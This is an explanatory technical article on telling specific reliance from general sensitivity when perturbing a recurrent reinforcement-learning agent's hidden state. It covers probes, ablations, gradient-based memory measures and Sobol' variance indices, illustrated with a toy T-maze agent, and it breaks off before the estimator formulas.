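# Telling specific reliance from general sensitivity when probing a recurrent agent's internal state

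## What a recurrent agent remembers, and what a perturbation can show

A recurrent agent is a program that chooses its actions one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, its internal state, from each step to the next. In a recurrent neural network, these numbers form a hidden vector, which the network rewrites at every step. Researchers want to know what the internal state contains and which of its contents the agent uses. A common way to find out is to deliberately change part of the state and observe what the agent does. The change is called a perturbation, and the part changed is called a component, which can be a single unit, a direction in the hidden vector, a subspace, or a group of these.

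The result is hard to interpret because a large change in the action may mean that the agent relied on the perturbed component, or that almost any disturbance of its state at that point would have changed the action. Telling these apart requires definitions that depend on how the agent gets from observation to action.

### The recurrent update

Agents need memory when the current observation leaves out something that matters. The standard name for this condition is partial observability, and the standard model of it is the partially observable Markov decision process: the environment has a true state that the agent never receives, and the agent gets only an observation $o_t$ that depends on it. As Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *POPGym Arcade*, explain, the best policy in such an environment has to take account of all earlier observations and actions. That record grows with every step,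 so a recurrent agent compresses it into a state of fixed size:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Here $f$ is the update and $\pi$ is the policy, which gives the probabilities from which the agent draws its action $a_t$. (Many agents also feed the previous action into $f$, but this doesn't affect what follows.) A perturbation of $h_t$ can therefore change the action at step $t$ and, through $f$, every later state.

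The classic test case is a maze shaped like a T. In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), Bakker gave an agent one of two observations at the foot of the T, 011 or 110, to indicate where the goal lay. Every cell of the corridor then produced the observation 101, and the junction produced 010. A correct turn earned a reward of 4, and a wrong one earned −0.1. Bakker varied the corridor from 5 to 70 steps. An agent built on long short-term memory, a recurrent network with gated memory cells, succeeded in all ten training runs at every length up to 50. The maze is useful here because two episodes with opposite cues look the same at the junction. If the agent turns north in one and south in the other, the difference must have come through $h_t$.

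The agent only has to remember one bit, but a trained state usually holds more. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, compared hidden vectors with the belief, which is the probability distribution over the environment's true states given the whole history. An agent that knows the belief needs nothing else from the past to act optimally. In a 50-step T-maze, the belief covers both the agent's position and the cue, about 6.7 bits in total. No network reached the maximum return if its hidden vector shared less than 5 bits with the belief.

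### Presence, sensitivity and reliance

"The agent remembers the cue" can mean three separate things: that the cue is present in $h_t$ (presence), that the action changes when something disturbs $h_t$ (sensitivity), or that the action depends on the cue as $h_t$ stores it (reliance).

Researchers usually test whether an agent's state contains information about a property by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict the property from the state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that a representation can hold "leftover" information that no later computation uses.

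A recurrent network can easily hold information, even without being trained to. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze recurrent networks at their random starting weights and trained only the layers around them. On a task that shows a one-bit cue and then blank observations, agents with a frozen gated recurrent unit recalled the cue every time at delays of up to 128 steps, and agents with a frozen linear recurrent unit did so at up to 256. The trained layers had learned to read the cue, so these agents did use it, but no training had shaped the recurrent part to keep it. The same frozen weights would have kept it just as well for a policy that ignored it. Lambrechts and colleagues observed presence without use more directly when they added four randomly drifting variables, irrelevant to the task, to the T-maze. Training reduced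 the information that the hidden vector held about these variables, but the vector still held more about them than about the relevant ones. This was because there was more to know about them, so the number of bits held about a variable is a poor guide to whether it matters to the task.

Information can be present in a recurrent agent's state yet have little effect on its behaviour. One example is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained several probes on the agent's recurrent state, then edited the state to change each probe's output. They measured effect as the share of cases in which the agent's behaviour changed to match the edit.

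| What the probe predicts | Probe accuracy (F1, out of 100) | Average effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was nearly as accurate as the one for box directions, but editing the state along it had almost no effect. This does not establish that the agent ignores the information. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the state at only one square of the board, and they suspect that the rest of the state still carried contradictory information. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, replacing some internal positions flips the prediction, even though probes recover little of the count from them.

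Testing an agent's general sensitivity requires no hypothesis about what its hidden state stores. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes a test that adds Gaussian noise to the whole hidden vector at one chosen step, changes nothing else, and follows the trajectory. In two arcade-style games, Bossfight and Bigfish, the state could wander for a long time before it approached a stable pattern again. This is evidence of how robust the policy is, but not of what any component stores.

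*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) measures sensitivity for named parts of the system. At 252 recorded moments, it applies six substitutions one at a time, each replacing an input or part of the carried state (for instance, setting the motor state to zero), and records the largest resulting change in any element of the action. We can use these results to rank the six substitutions, but not to tell reliance from general fragility, because the substitutions differ in size as well as in target. One of them erases 82 input values at once.

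Reliance is the narrowest claim of the three. An agent relies on its stored cue if changing "north" to "south" in the state makes it turn south. If it stalls or walks into a wall instead, the experiment shows only that the change did damage. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a study of language models, brought this distinction into wide use by removing a property from a representation and measuring the effect on behaviour. Its control, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes it, removes as many directions as were removed for the property, but chooses them at random.

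### Measuring memory by watching

One can also try to measure memory without touching the agent. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, did this a decade ago, with a quantity that needs only a record of behaviour:

$$I(A_t;\, Z_{1:t-1} \mid X_t)$$

$X_t$ is the current observation, $A_t$ is the action, and $Z_{1:t-1}$ is all the earlier observations, actions and rewards. The expression is the conditional mutual information, in bits, that the history adds about the action beyond the current observation. It is zero when the action depends on the current observation alone. Dann and colleagues split it by lag, so that $M_1$ is what the previous step adds, $M_2$ is what the step before that adds beyond $M_1$, and so on back to the start.

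An agent that has mastered the T-maze turns north at the junction in half of its episodes and south in the other half, always on the observation 010. The earlier corridor steps add no information about the turn, since every corridor cell looks the same and the agent always moves forward. Every term is therefore zero until the lag reaches the starting position, where the term is one bit. Dann and colleagues proved that the sum of the terms from $M_1$ upward never exceeds the logarithm of the smallest number of memory values with which any agent could produce the same behaviour. One bit therefore means at least two values, which is the number the maze requires.

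They applied the method to 49 deep Q-networks, agents that choose moves in Atari games from the last four frames, and recorded 10,000 games for each. To guard against chance, they replaced the real actions with randomly drawn ones 100 times and kept an estimate only if it reached the 95th percentile of the estimates from the random actions. The agents used the older frames much more in some games than in others.

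The bound depends only on the agent's behaviour, so it holds however the agent works inside, but it cannot locate a memory in a particular component. It can also miss a memory that the agent uses. Suppose the agent walks along the north wall after one cue and the south wall after the other, and can observe at the junction which wall it is next to. The current observation now reveals the cue, the history adds nothing, and the measure falls to zero. Yet the policy may still be taking the cue from its hidden vector and ignoring the wall. Because the wall and the stored cue always agree, observation alone cannot show which one the policy uses, and an experimenter has to change one while leaving the other alone. Dann and colleagues left active manipulation to later work. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, 2025) proposes a more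 recent measure of memory use, which takes derivatives of the output with respect to past observations.

### General sensitivity and excess effect

Once a researcher does intervene, the random control from amnesic probing suggests what to compare the result with. Let $d$ be some measure of how far the output moves, such as the change in the probability of turning north. Take $K$ disturbances $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_K$ of comparable size, apply each of them to the state at step $t$, and average:

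$$G(t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t + \delta_k),\; \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)$$

This is the general sensitivity at step $t$. The disturbances have to match the perturbation under study in size and timing while aiming at something else, and choosing them well is a problem in its own right. Now let $E_i(t)$ be the same distance for a perturbation that changes component $i$ alone. The excess effect of the component is

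$$E_i(t) - G(t)$$

Some invented numbers show why the subtraction helps. One agent reaches the junction firmly set on turning north. Matched disturbances shift its probability of turning north by 0.10 on average, and reversing the stored cue shifts it by 0.80, so the excess is 0.70. A second, badly trained agent arrives undecided. Matched disturbances shift its probability by 0.45, and reversing its cue shifts it by 0.50. The excess is only 0.05, although the 0.50 alone would look like a strong effect.

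Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made a comparison of this kind on another recurrent Sokoban agent. They built levels with a short route and a long one. To push the agent onto the long route, they added vectors to its state that, according to their probes, stood for plans such as "never step on this square". As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. At the agent's first layer, the probe vectors worked in 94.6% of cases and the control vectors in 33.7%, a difference of about 61 percentage points. In a similar test with box routes at the third layer, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. These are success rates over whole episodes rather than distances at a single step, but the control can be subtracted in the same way. The 33.7% is high for vectors with no meaning, perhaps because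 anything that spoils the short route leaves the long one as the next best option. The control vectors' success rate also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32.7 points over five sets, so an average over a few controls is an unreliable estimate of $G(t)$.

A positive excess is evidence of specific reliance because it rules out the explanation that the agent would have reacted to any disturbance. It is not proof, for three reasons. First, the excess measures size and ignores direction, so a perturbation that makes the agent freeze can score as high as one that makes it turn the other way. Second, the component may carry more than its label suggests. *Causality ≠ Decodability* notes that its own interventions identify which positions influence the prediction, but not whether those positions carry the count or some intermediate signal. Third, random disturbances can be too weak a baseline.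 In a state with 32 channels per square, like that of the Sokoban agent, a random vector typically has an overlap of only about 0.18 with any given direction. If the policy uses just a few directions, most random vectors will have little overlap with them, and any component that lies along one of them will show an excess whatever it stores.

A low or negative excess is no more conclusive, because the agent may keep a second copy of the cue elsewhere. The result can also depend on the method of intervention. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared three ways to remove a property from a language model's representations. With the older method, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property in two cases out of three, but this never happened with the two more precise methods.

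This vocabulary is not settled. Authors use the terms "use", "importance", "causal effect" and "sensitivity", often with overlapping meanings. $G(t)$, $E_i(t)$, "excess effect" and "specific reliance" are working definitions. Specific reliance means dependence on a component or its content that goes beyond general sensitivity and moves the output in the direction expected from the content.

### A toy agent

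In a trained network nobody knows the right answer in advance, so it helps to have a case simple enough to solve by hand. Reduce the maze agent to a single score for the turn:

$$y = c \cdot g + 0.5\,n$$

A positive score favours north and a negative one south. The component $c$ is the stored cue, $g$ marks the junction, and $n$ is a nuisance unit that is irrelevant to the task but still affects the score. All three are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Similar signals appear in real test environments. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023), for example, uses a T-maze whose observations contain a clue, a flag that goes up one step before the junction, and a channel of random noise.

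In a real maze, a natural junction marker would be 0 in the corridor and 1 at the junction. The toy's marker has mean 0 instead, so it must sometimes be negative, and then the cue pushes the wrong way. A mean of 0 simplifies the arithmetic for both the slopes of the score and the shares of its variance.

When $g = 0$, the state fully contains the cue and a probe could read it without error, but perturbing $c$ does not change the score. The agent still needs the cue at the junction, where $g = 1$. If the changed value stays in the state until then, it will have its full effect on the score, and a reversed cue will push the agent towards the wrong turn.

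## Changing one part of the state at a time

The simplest test of a component is to change it, hold the others fixed, and measure how much the output changes. Researchers compute the derivative of the output with respect to the component, move the component by a small finite amount, or remove it, for instance by setting it to zero. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) counts both derivatives and finite steps as one-at-a-time methods, provided that only one factor moves. All of these tests are local, meaning that the result applies to the state the experimenter started from.

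### Slopes, steps and removals

One formula covers all three. Yu and Joseph (2026), in *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*, give it under the name "elementary effect", which goes back to a 1991 paper by Morris:

$$e_i(x) = \frac{y(x_1, \dots, x_i + \Delta, \dots, x_p) - y(x)}{\Delta}$$

Here $y$ is the output, $x$ is the state with its $p$ components, and $\Delta$ is the size of the step. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the ratio becomes the derivative, or slope. Choosing $\Delta = -x_i$ removes component $i$ by setting it to zero.

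The toy agent's score is $y = c \cdot g + 0.5\,n$, so its slope is $g$ with respect to the cue $c$, $c$ with respect to the junction marker $g$, and always 0.5 with respect to the nuisance unit $n$.

| Starting state | Slope for $c$ | Slope for $g$ | Slope for $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean state ($c = g = n = 0$) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Junction, cue north ($c = g = 1$) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The mean is a bad starting point here because an experimenter who starts there finds only $n$, the one component with no bearing on the task. Larger steps don't help, since changing $c$ by any amount has no effect as long as $g$ is zero.

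At $c = g = 1$ the slopes for all three components are nonzero, but they still do not show that $c$ and $g$ act only together. A second agent with the score $y' = c + g - 1 + 0.5\,n$, in which the cue and the marker contribute separately, has the same score and slopes at this state. The two agents also respond identically to any finite change in a single component, including its removal, because each score is linear in each component. Only an experiment that changes $c$ and $g$ at once can tell the agents apart. Setting both to zero lowers the first score by 1 and the second by 2.

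The slopes also give the general sensitivity with little extra calculation. In a state with three components, a small step of length $\varepsilon$ in a random direction moves the score, on average, by half of $\varepsilon$ times the length of the gradient, which is the vector of the three slopes. At $c = g = 1$ the gradient has length 1.5, so the general sensitivity is $0.75\,\varepsilon$. A step of the same length along $c$ moves the score by $\varepsilon$, an excess of $0.25\,\varepsilon$, while $n$ falls short by $0.25\,\varepsilon$. Subtracting the general sensitivity therefore separates the cue from the nuisance unit at the junction. At the mean state, however, $n$ has an excess of $0.25\,\varepsilon$ and $c$ and $g$ fall short by as much, so correcting for general sensitivity cannot make up for a badly chosen starting state.

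### Removing a component from a trained agent

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) studied an agent that moves along a track and has to stop in a reward zone. On half of the trials no cue marks the zone, so the agent has to track its position by adding up its own speed. They described the network's activity by its principal components, which are directions ranked by how much of the activity's variance each explains. They then clamped the components one at a time at a fixed value, leaving the others free.

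The sixth component explains only 4.1% of the variance, yet clamping it cut performance on the uncued trials by 93%. How much a component varies is evidently a poor guide to how much the agent needs it. Hawes and Nolan also checked whether the clamp had driven the network into abnormal states, and found that the activity stayed on its usual trajectory and individual units fired within their usual range. By contrast, when they multiplied all the recurrent weights by 1.1, the activity went far outside its normal region and the agent earned 12.8% of rewards.

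That check doesn't rule out general sensitivity, because another disturbance of the same size might have done equal harm. The results for the third component help rule it out. The third component explains more of the variance than the sixth, so clamping it removes more of the state's normal variation, but this made little difference at the speeds used in training. The network can evidently work without a component of that size. Clamping the third component did matter at other speeds, so a harmless removal shows only that the agent didn't need the component under the test conditions.

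A component can also be a group of units. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the same Sokoban agent that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had probed the year before. They sorted the 96 channels of its hidden state by inspection and labelled 59 of them path channels, because these appeared to hold the planned moves of the boxes and the agent. To test a channel, they erased only the value it carried over from the previous step, rather than setting the whole channel to zero, and let the network recompute it from the current observation and the other channels. The channel could still take part in the current decision but could no longer store information between steps.

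| Channels that lost their carried-over value | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between the two groups of 37 channels matters most, because erasing more channels would probably do more harm whatever they store. Erasing the 37 path channels does about four times as much harm as erasing the other 37. However, the control doesn't match how far the erasure moves the state. If path channels carry larger values than the others, some of the difference could come from the size of the disturbance.

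The results of both experiments depend on what replaces the removed value. Removing a single component can also fail to reveal that the agent relies on it if the state holds a backup elsewhere.

### Carrying derivatives back through time

A cue that the toy agent holds in the corridor affects its score only later, at the junction. To find such delayed influences, researchers apply the chain rule backwards through the recurrent update. For an output $y_s$ and an earlier observation $o_t$,

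$$\frac{\partial y_s}{\partial o_t} = \frac{\partial y_s}{\partial h_s}\;\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial h_{s-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\;\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial o_t}$$

Each factor in the middle describes how a small change in the state at one step affects the state at the next. Software that trains neural networks computes such products, so one backward pass gives the slopes of an output with respect to every earlier observation. Engineers often cut this pass off after a fixed number of steps during training, a practice that *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?* (2026) traces to 1990. For measurement, the pass must run all the way back, because anything before a cut would appear to have no influence.

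Small differences in how much each step scales a disturbance compound. After 20 steps, a disturbance multiplied by 0.9 at every step has shrunk to about 12% of its original size, while one multiplied by 1.1 has grown almost sevenfold.

The compounding can also hide a memory completely. A single memory unit with the update $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t)$ has two stable values, about +0.96 and −0.96, so it can store one bit, such as north or south. Near either value, a small nudge shrinks to about a sixth of its size at every step, and after ten steps the derivative is below one ten-millionth. Yet if an experimenter changes +0.96 to −0.96, the unit stays at −0.96 indefinitely and the agent turns the other way. The unit is a good memory because it corrects small errors, which also makes its derivative almost zero. A near-zero derivative is therefore weak evidence that an agent does not rely on a stored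 bit, and fully reversing the bit is the better test.

### Temporal Range

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues condense these slopes into a single number, Temporal Range, which is meant to tell how many steps back a policy looks. They take a window of $T$ steps, average the influence of each observation over all later outputs in the window, and then compute an average lag weighted by influence:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\left\lVert\frac{\partial y_s}{\partial o_t}\right\rVert, \qquad \hat\rho_T = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} w_t}$$

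The experiments used four kinds of trained network: a gated recurrent unit (GRU); a long short-term memory network (LSTM); Long Expressive Memory (LEM), which keeps gradients stable over long spans; and LinOSS, a state-space model built from linear oscillators. One task was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart and can observe everything it needs. Other versions of CartPole hid positions or added noise. The tasks also included Repeat First, in which the agent has to recall an early observation, and Copy-$k$, in which it has to output the observation from exactly $k$ steps ago.

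Copy-$k$ has a known right answer, and the scores look badly wrong. At $k = 1$ the LEM network earned a return of 0.975 out of 1, so it had clearly learned to copy the previous observation, but its Temporal Range was 10.6 steps. Most of this discrepancy comes from the definition of Temporal Range rather than from the slopes.

Take a perfect copier that repeats the previous observation at every step. Each observation then influences exactly one later output. Averaging over the $T-t$ later outputs makes its weight proportional to $1/(T-t)$. The formula next multiplies this weight by the lag, but it counts the lag from the end of the window, not from the output that the observation influenced. The two factors cancel, so each of the $T-1$ observations adds the same amount to the numerator, and the score is

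$$\hat\rho_T = \frac{T-1}{1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{T-1}}$$

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues list a window of 32 steps among their settings, which gives a score of 31/4.03, or 7.7, for an agent that never looks back more than one step. For larger $k$, the same reasoning gives $T-k$ in the numerator and a sum that starts at $1/k$ in the denominator. Their appendix proves that a copier scores exactly $k$ when it copies only at the last step and outputs zero at every earlier step, but the trained agents act at every step.

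| Task | Perfect copier | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy $k=1$ | 7.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| Copy $k=3$ | 11.5 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| Copy $k=5$ | 13.9 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 14.7 |
| Copy $k=10$ | 18.4 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

A variant of the measure supports this account. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the maximum influence over later outputs instead of the average, the LEM and GRU networks both scored 16.0 at $k = 1$. A perfect one-step copier would get the same score in a 32-step window, because every observation would have equal weight and the lags from 1 to 31 average 16.

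The GRU's 8.4 is close to the ideal 7.7, while the LEM network's 10.6 is about three steps above it, an excess that may reflect real slopes on older observations. The comparison also changes the reading of CartPole, where the LEM and LSTM networks scored 9.9 and 9.6. An agent whose output always depended on the observation two steps back would also score 9.9, so these scores may not show that both networks really rely on a longer history than the task requires, which is how Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues interpreted them. Some results remain odd, such as the GRU's score of 7.9 at $k = 3$, which is well below the perfect copier's even though its return was 0.949. The GRU's slopes must have been largest either for observations more recent than the one it had to copy or for outputs near the end of the window.

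Counting each lag from the output in question would remove the distortion, so a perfect one-step copier would score 1. As defined, Temporal Range is better suited to comparing agents on windows of equal length than to measuring how many steps back an agent looks.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also ran a window ablation, in which they rebuilt the hidden state at every step from only the last $m$ observations, with $m$ ranging from 1 to 64, and recorded the return. An agent that copies from $k$ steps ago needs $k+1$ observations. At $k = 1$, the GRU and LSTM networks did best with a window of 2 and the other two with a window of 4, far closer to the true requirement than their Temporal Ranges of 8 to 12. At $k = 10$, all four did best with a window of 16, the smallest tested above the required 11. The ablations therefore contradict the Temporal Range scores at short lags, although Lafuente-Mercado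 and colleagues present them as confirming the scores.

The score did work as a generous upper bound. Larger LEM networks with windows one step longer than the measured range reached normalized returns of 0.97 on Copy $k=3$ and 0.98 on Copy $k=10$. With half the window, the return at $k=10$ fell to 0.05 because nine observations cannot reach back far enough.

Window ablations can mislead because a state rebuilt from a few observations may differ from any state the agent met in training. On CartPole, a window of one observation hurt some networks' performance even though the current observation contains nearly everything the task requires, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect this kind of mismatch. Training a second agent without the memory avoids the problem. *MemJev* (2026), which describes a robot policy with recurrent visual memory, includes both experiments. The ablation clears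 the state at every decision and rebuilds it from the latest eight frames, while the retraining gives the model only those eight frames from the start. Retraining without memory lowered success from 57.3% to 38.2%, a drop that mismatch cannot explain. This is evidence that memory helps on these tasks, but not that the original agent relied on any particular part of its state.

### Recall density and injected noise

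Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, avoid the problem with lags by taking slopes from one output only, near the end of an episode. Their agents estimate a value $Q$ for each possible action, which is the total reward the agent expects after taking it. The recall density is the share of the total slope that belongs to the observation at step $t$:

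$$\delta_Q(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \partial Q_n(a) / \partial o_t \rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n}\sum_a \lVert \partial Q_n(a) / \partial o_i \rVert_1}$$

Here $n$ is the step at which the agent estimates the values, and the norm sums the absolute slopes over all pixels. Wang and colleagues rescale each episode to run from 0 to 1 and average over many episodes, so the result does not depend on a few hand-picked examples.

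The test environments are ten games, each in two versions. In the partially observable version, the agent has to remember earlier observations, while in the fully observable version, the current screen contains everything it needs. The fully observable version serves as a control task because the true value depends only on the present, so older observations should have no influence. Wang and colleagues also gave their networks a connection that bypasses the memory, so an agent could ignore its memory entirely.

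In the fully observable versions, observations from the first two thirds of an episode accounted for a substantial share of the slope across the memory models and all the games. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing and regard it as a failure to assign credit correctly. They obtained similar results with three training algorithms. The slopes do not prove an error, since earlier screens often predict the current one and a network can draw on both and still estimate the value correctly. Recall density is also a share, so an agent whose memory hardly affects its values can have the same density as one whose memory dominates them, if the slopes have the same proportions.

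Wang and colleagues also made finite changes to test whether old observations can change behaviour. They recorded episodes, added noise to a single past frame, and ran the agent's network on the altered recording with the other frames intact. In CartPole, a corrupted frame could still change the chosen action 50 and even 100 steps later. Noise might affect the network's image processing as well as its memory, so they also shuffled the first few observations of an episode. Each frame was still familiar and only the order was new, so any later effect had to come through memory. The shuffling also changed values and actions.

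These experiments show that a disturbance can persist in the state and affect a decision much later. But they test sensitivity, not reliance, because random noise has no content that predicts a particular action.

### How much of the space a local test leaves out

Outside machine learning, the standard objection to one-at-a-time methods is geometric. Saltelli and Annoni put it forward in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Suppose that a model has ten factors, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1, so that the possible combinations fill a ten-dimensional cube. An experimenter starts at the centre and moves one factor at a time. No tested point is then more than 0.5 from the centre, and all of them lie within the ball that just fits inside the cube. For $p$ factors, the ball's share of the cube is

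$$\frac{\pi^{p/2}}{2^p\,\Gamma(p/2 + 1)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. In three dimensions the share is about a half, but in ten it is 0.25%, which leaves 99.75% of the space unexplored. For 32 factors, the number of channels in one layer of the Sokoban agent, it is about one part in $10^{15}$. Even these figures flatter the method, because the tested points lie on a cross inside the ball and do not fill it.

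Changing one factor at a time leaves part of the input space unexplored, which matters when factors interact. In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for certain combinations of its inputs. An experimenter who moves one input at a time away from a safe baseline may never find those combinations. The practice is still common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from many disciplines and found that 42% failed to explore the input space properly.

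The objection is weaker for a recurrent agent than the percentages suggest. A modeller who does not know the true values of ten parameters has good reason to care about the whole cube. An experimenter who wants to know why an agent turned north at a particular junction can read the exact state from the network, so the test should start from that state. Trained networks also tend to use a small part of the space open to them, so most of the cube is irrelevant to what the agent does. In the agent that Hawes and Nolan studied, 15 principal components were enough for more than 99% of the rewards at familiar speeds. Local tests are easy to interpret too, because when only one component has moved, the change in the output must have come from it.

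A local result cannot support a claim about other states, as the toy agent's zero slope for the cue in the corridor illustrates.

The usual remedy is to repeat the local test from many starting points, as Morris proposed in 1991. For each component, the experimenter records the mean and standard deviation of its elementary effects. With $l$ starting states and $p$ components, this takes $l(p+1)$ runs, so 50 states and 32 components need 1,650. Yu and Joseph recommend one-at-a-time designs for screening, which means finding the few factors that matter, because these designs don't need a fitted model of the output or extra assumptions. For an agent, the natural starting points are states it has visited.

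In the toy agent, the slope for $c$ equals $g$ and the slope for $g$ equals $c$, so over many states each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The slope for $n$ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0. Again, only the nuisance unit has a nonzero mean slope, because the positive and negative slopes for $c$ and $g$ cancel. The standard deviations show that the effects of $c$ and $g$ depend on the state, but not which part of it. A component that acted alone through a curved response, such as $c^2/2$, would also have a mean slope of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Squaring the effects before averaging prevents the cancellation. If the steps are drawn from each component's whole range, this also yields an estimate of the total index, the share of the output's variance that involves a component, alone or in interaction.

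## Dividing the output's variance among parts of the state

In a global sensitivity analysis, the experimenter draws many states at random, varying every component over its whole range, and records the output for each. The experimenter then calculates how much of the output's variance comes from each component alone and how much comes from combinations. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' published the standard method in 1993. The result doesn't depend on a single starting state, and it can reveal components that affect the output only in combination with others.

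### The decomposition

Suppose that the output $y$ depends on $k$ components $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and that these are independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others. (The components of a trained agent's state are usually correlated, which changes what the shares mean.) The decomposition starts from the overall mean. It then adds a term for how the average output shifts when one component has a known value, and a term for what a known pair adds beyond its two members:

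$$f_0 = E(y), \qquad f_i = E(y \mid x_i) - f_0, \qquad f_{ij} = E(y \mid x_i, x_j) - f_i - f_j - f_0$$

Terms for three or more components follow the same pattern, and all the terms together add up exactly to $y$. Each term averages to zero over any one of its own components, because the subtractions have already removed whatever the smaller combinations explain. For any two different terms, at least one component appears in one but not in the other, and averaging their product over that component gives zero. The cross products therefore drop out of the variance and leave a plain sum:

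$$V(y) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{12\dots k}$$

Here $V_i$ is the variance of $f_i$, $V_{ij}$ is the variance of $f_{ij}$, and so on. Dividing by $V(y)$ turns these into shares that add up to 1. The first-order index $S_i = V_i / V(y)$ is the share that component $i$ explains by itself, and the pairwise index $S_{ij} = V_{ij} / V(y)$ is the share from the interaction of components $i$ and $j$.

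The full list of shares soon becomes unmanageable. Ten components already produce 1,023 terms, 45 of them for pairs, as Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) point out in *sensobol*, which describes a software package for these methods. The usual solution is the total index, which collects every term that involves component $i$:

$$T_i = \frac{E\big[V(y \mid x_{\sim i})\big]}{V(y)}$$

The symbol $x_{\sim i}$ stands for all the components except $i$. The numerator is the variance of the output when component $i$ varies and the others are held fixed, averaged over all settings of the others. If a component's total index is zero, an experimenter can freeze it at any value in its range without changing the output, which a first-order index of zero does not guarantee.

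### The toy agent's shares

In the toy agent's score, $y = c \cdot g + 0.5\,n$, the cue $c$, the marker $g$ and $n$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the mean score is 0. If only the cue is known, the average score is still 0, because the marker averages to 0. The same is true if only the marker is known, because the cue averages to 0. So $f_c$ and $f_g$ are both zero. If only $n$ is known, the average score is $0.5\,n$, which has variance 0.25. If $c$ and $g$ are both known, the average score is their product, which has variance $E(c^2)\,E(g^2) = 1$. All other terms are zero, so the total variance is $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$.

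| Component | First-order index | Interaction of $c$ with $g$ | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue $c$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Junction marker $g$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Nuisance unit $n$ | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |

The total indices add up to 1.8 because the interaction counts once for $c$ and once for $g$.

An experimenter who computed only first-order indices would conclude that only the nuisance unit matters and would miss the stored cue. A plot can help catch this error. Puy and colleagues suggest plotting the output against one component, dividing the axis into narrow bins and averaging the output within each bin. The variance of these averages is $V_i$. For a cue that takes a continuous range of values, every bin averages zero, but the variance within a bin is $c^2 + 0.25$, so the points spread out more as $c$ moves away from zero in either direction. A flat line of averages with a changing spread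 means that the component affects the output through interactions with other components.

The indices also distinguish two agents that the one-at-a-time tests at the junction could not. The second agent's score, $c + g - 1 + 0.5\,n$, has a variance of 2.25. The first-order index is 0.44 for the cue, 0.44 for the marker and 0.11 for the nuisance unit. Each total index equals the first-order index because the score has no interaction terms.

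### Estimating the indices

For a trained network nobody can work out these averages by hand, so researchers estimate them by sampling:

1. Draw $2N$ random states and arrange them in two matrices, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows (one per state) and $k$ columns (one per component).
2. For each component $i$, copy $A$ and replace its column $i$ with column $i$ of $B$. Call the result $A_B^{(i)}$.
3. Run the model on every row of $A$, of $B$ and of the $k$ mixed matrices, which takes $N(k+2)$ runs.
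4. Estimate $V(y)$ from the outputs for $A$ and $B$, then compute the indices.

Among the many published formulas, the Saltelli estimator is a common choice for the first-order index and the Jansen estimator for the total index:

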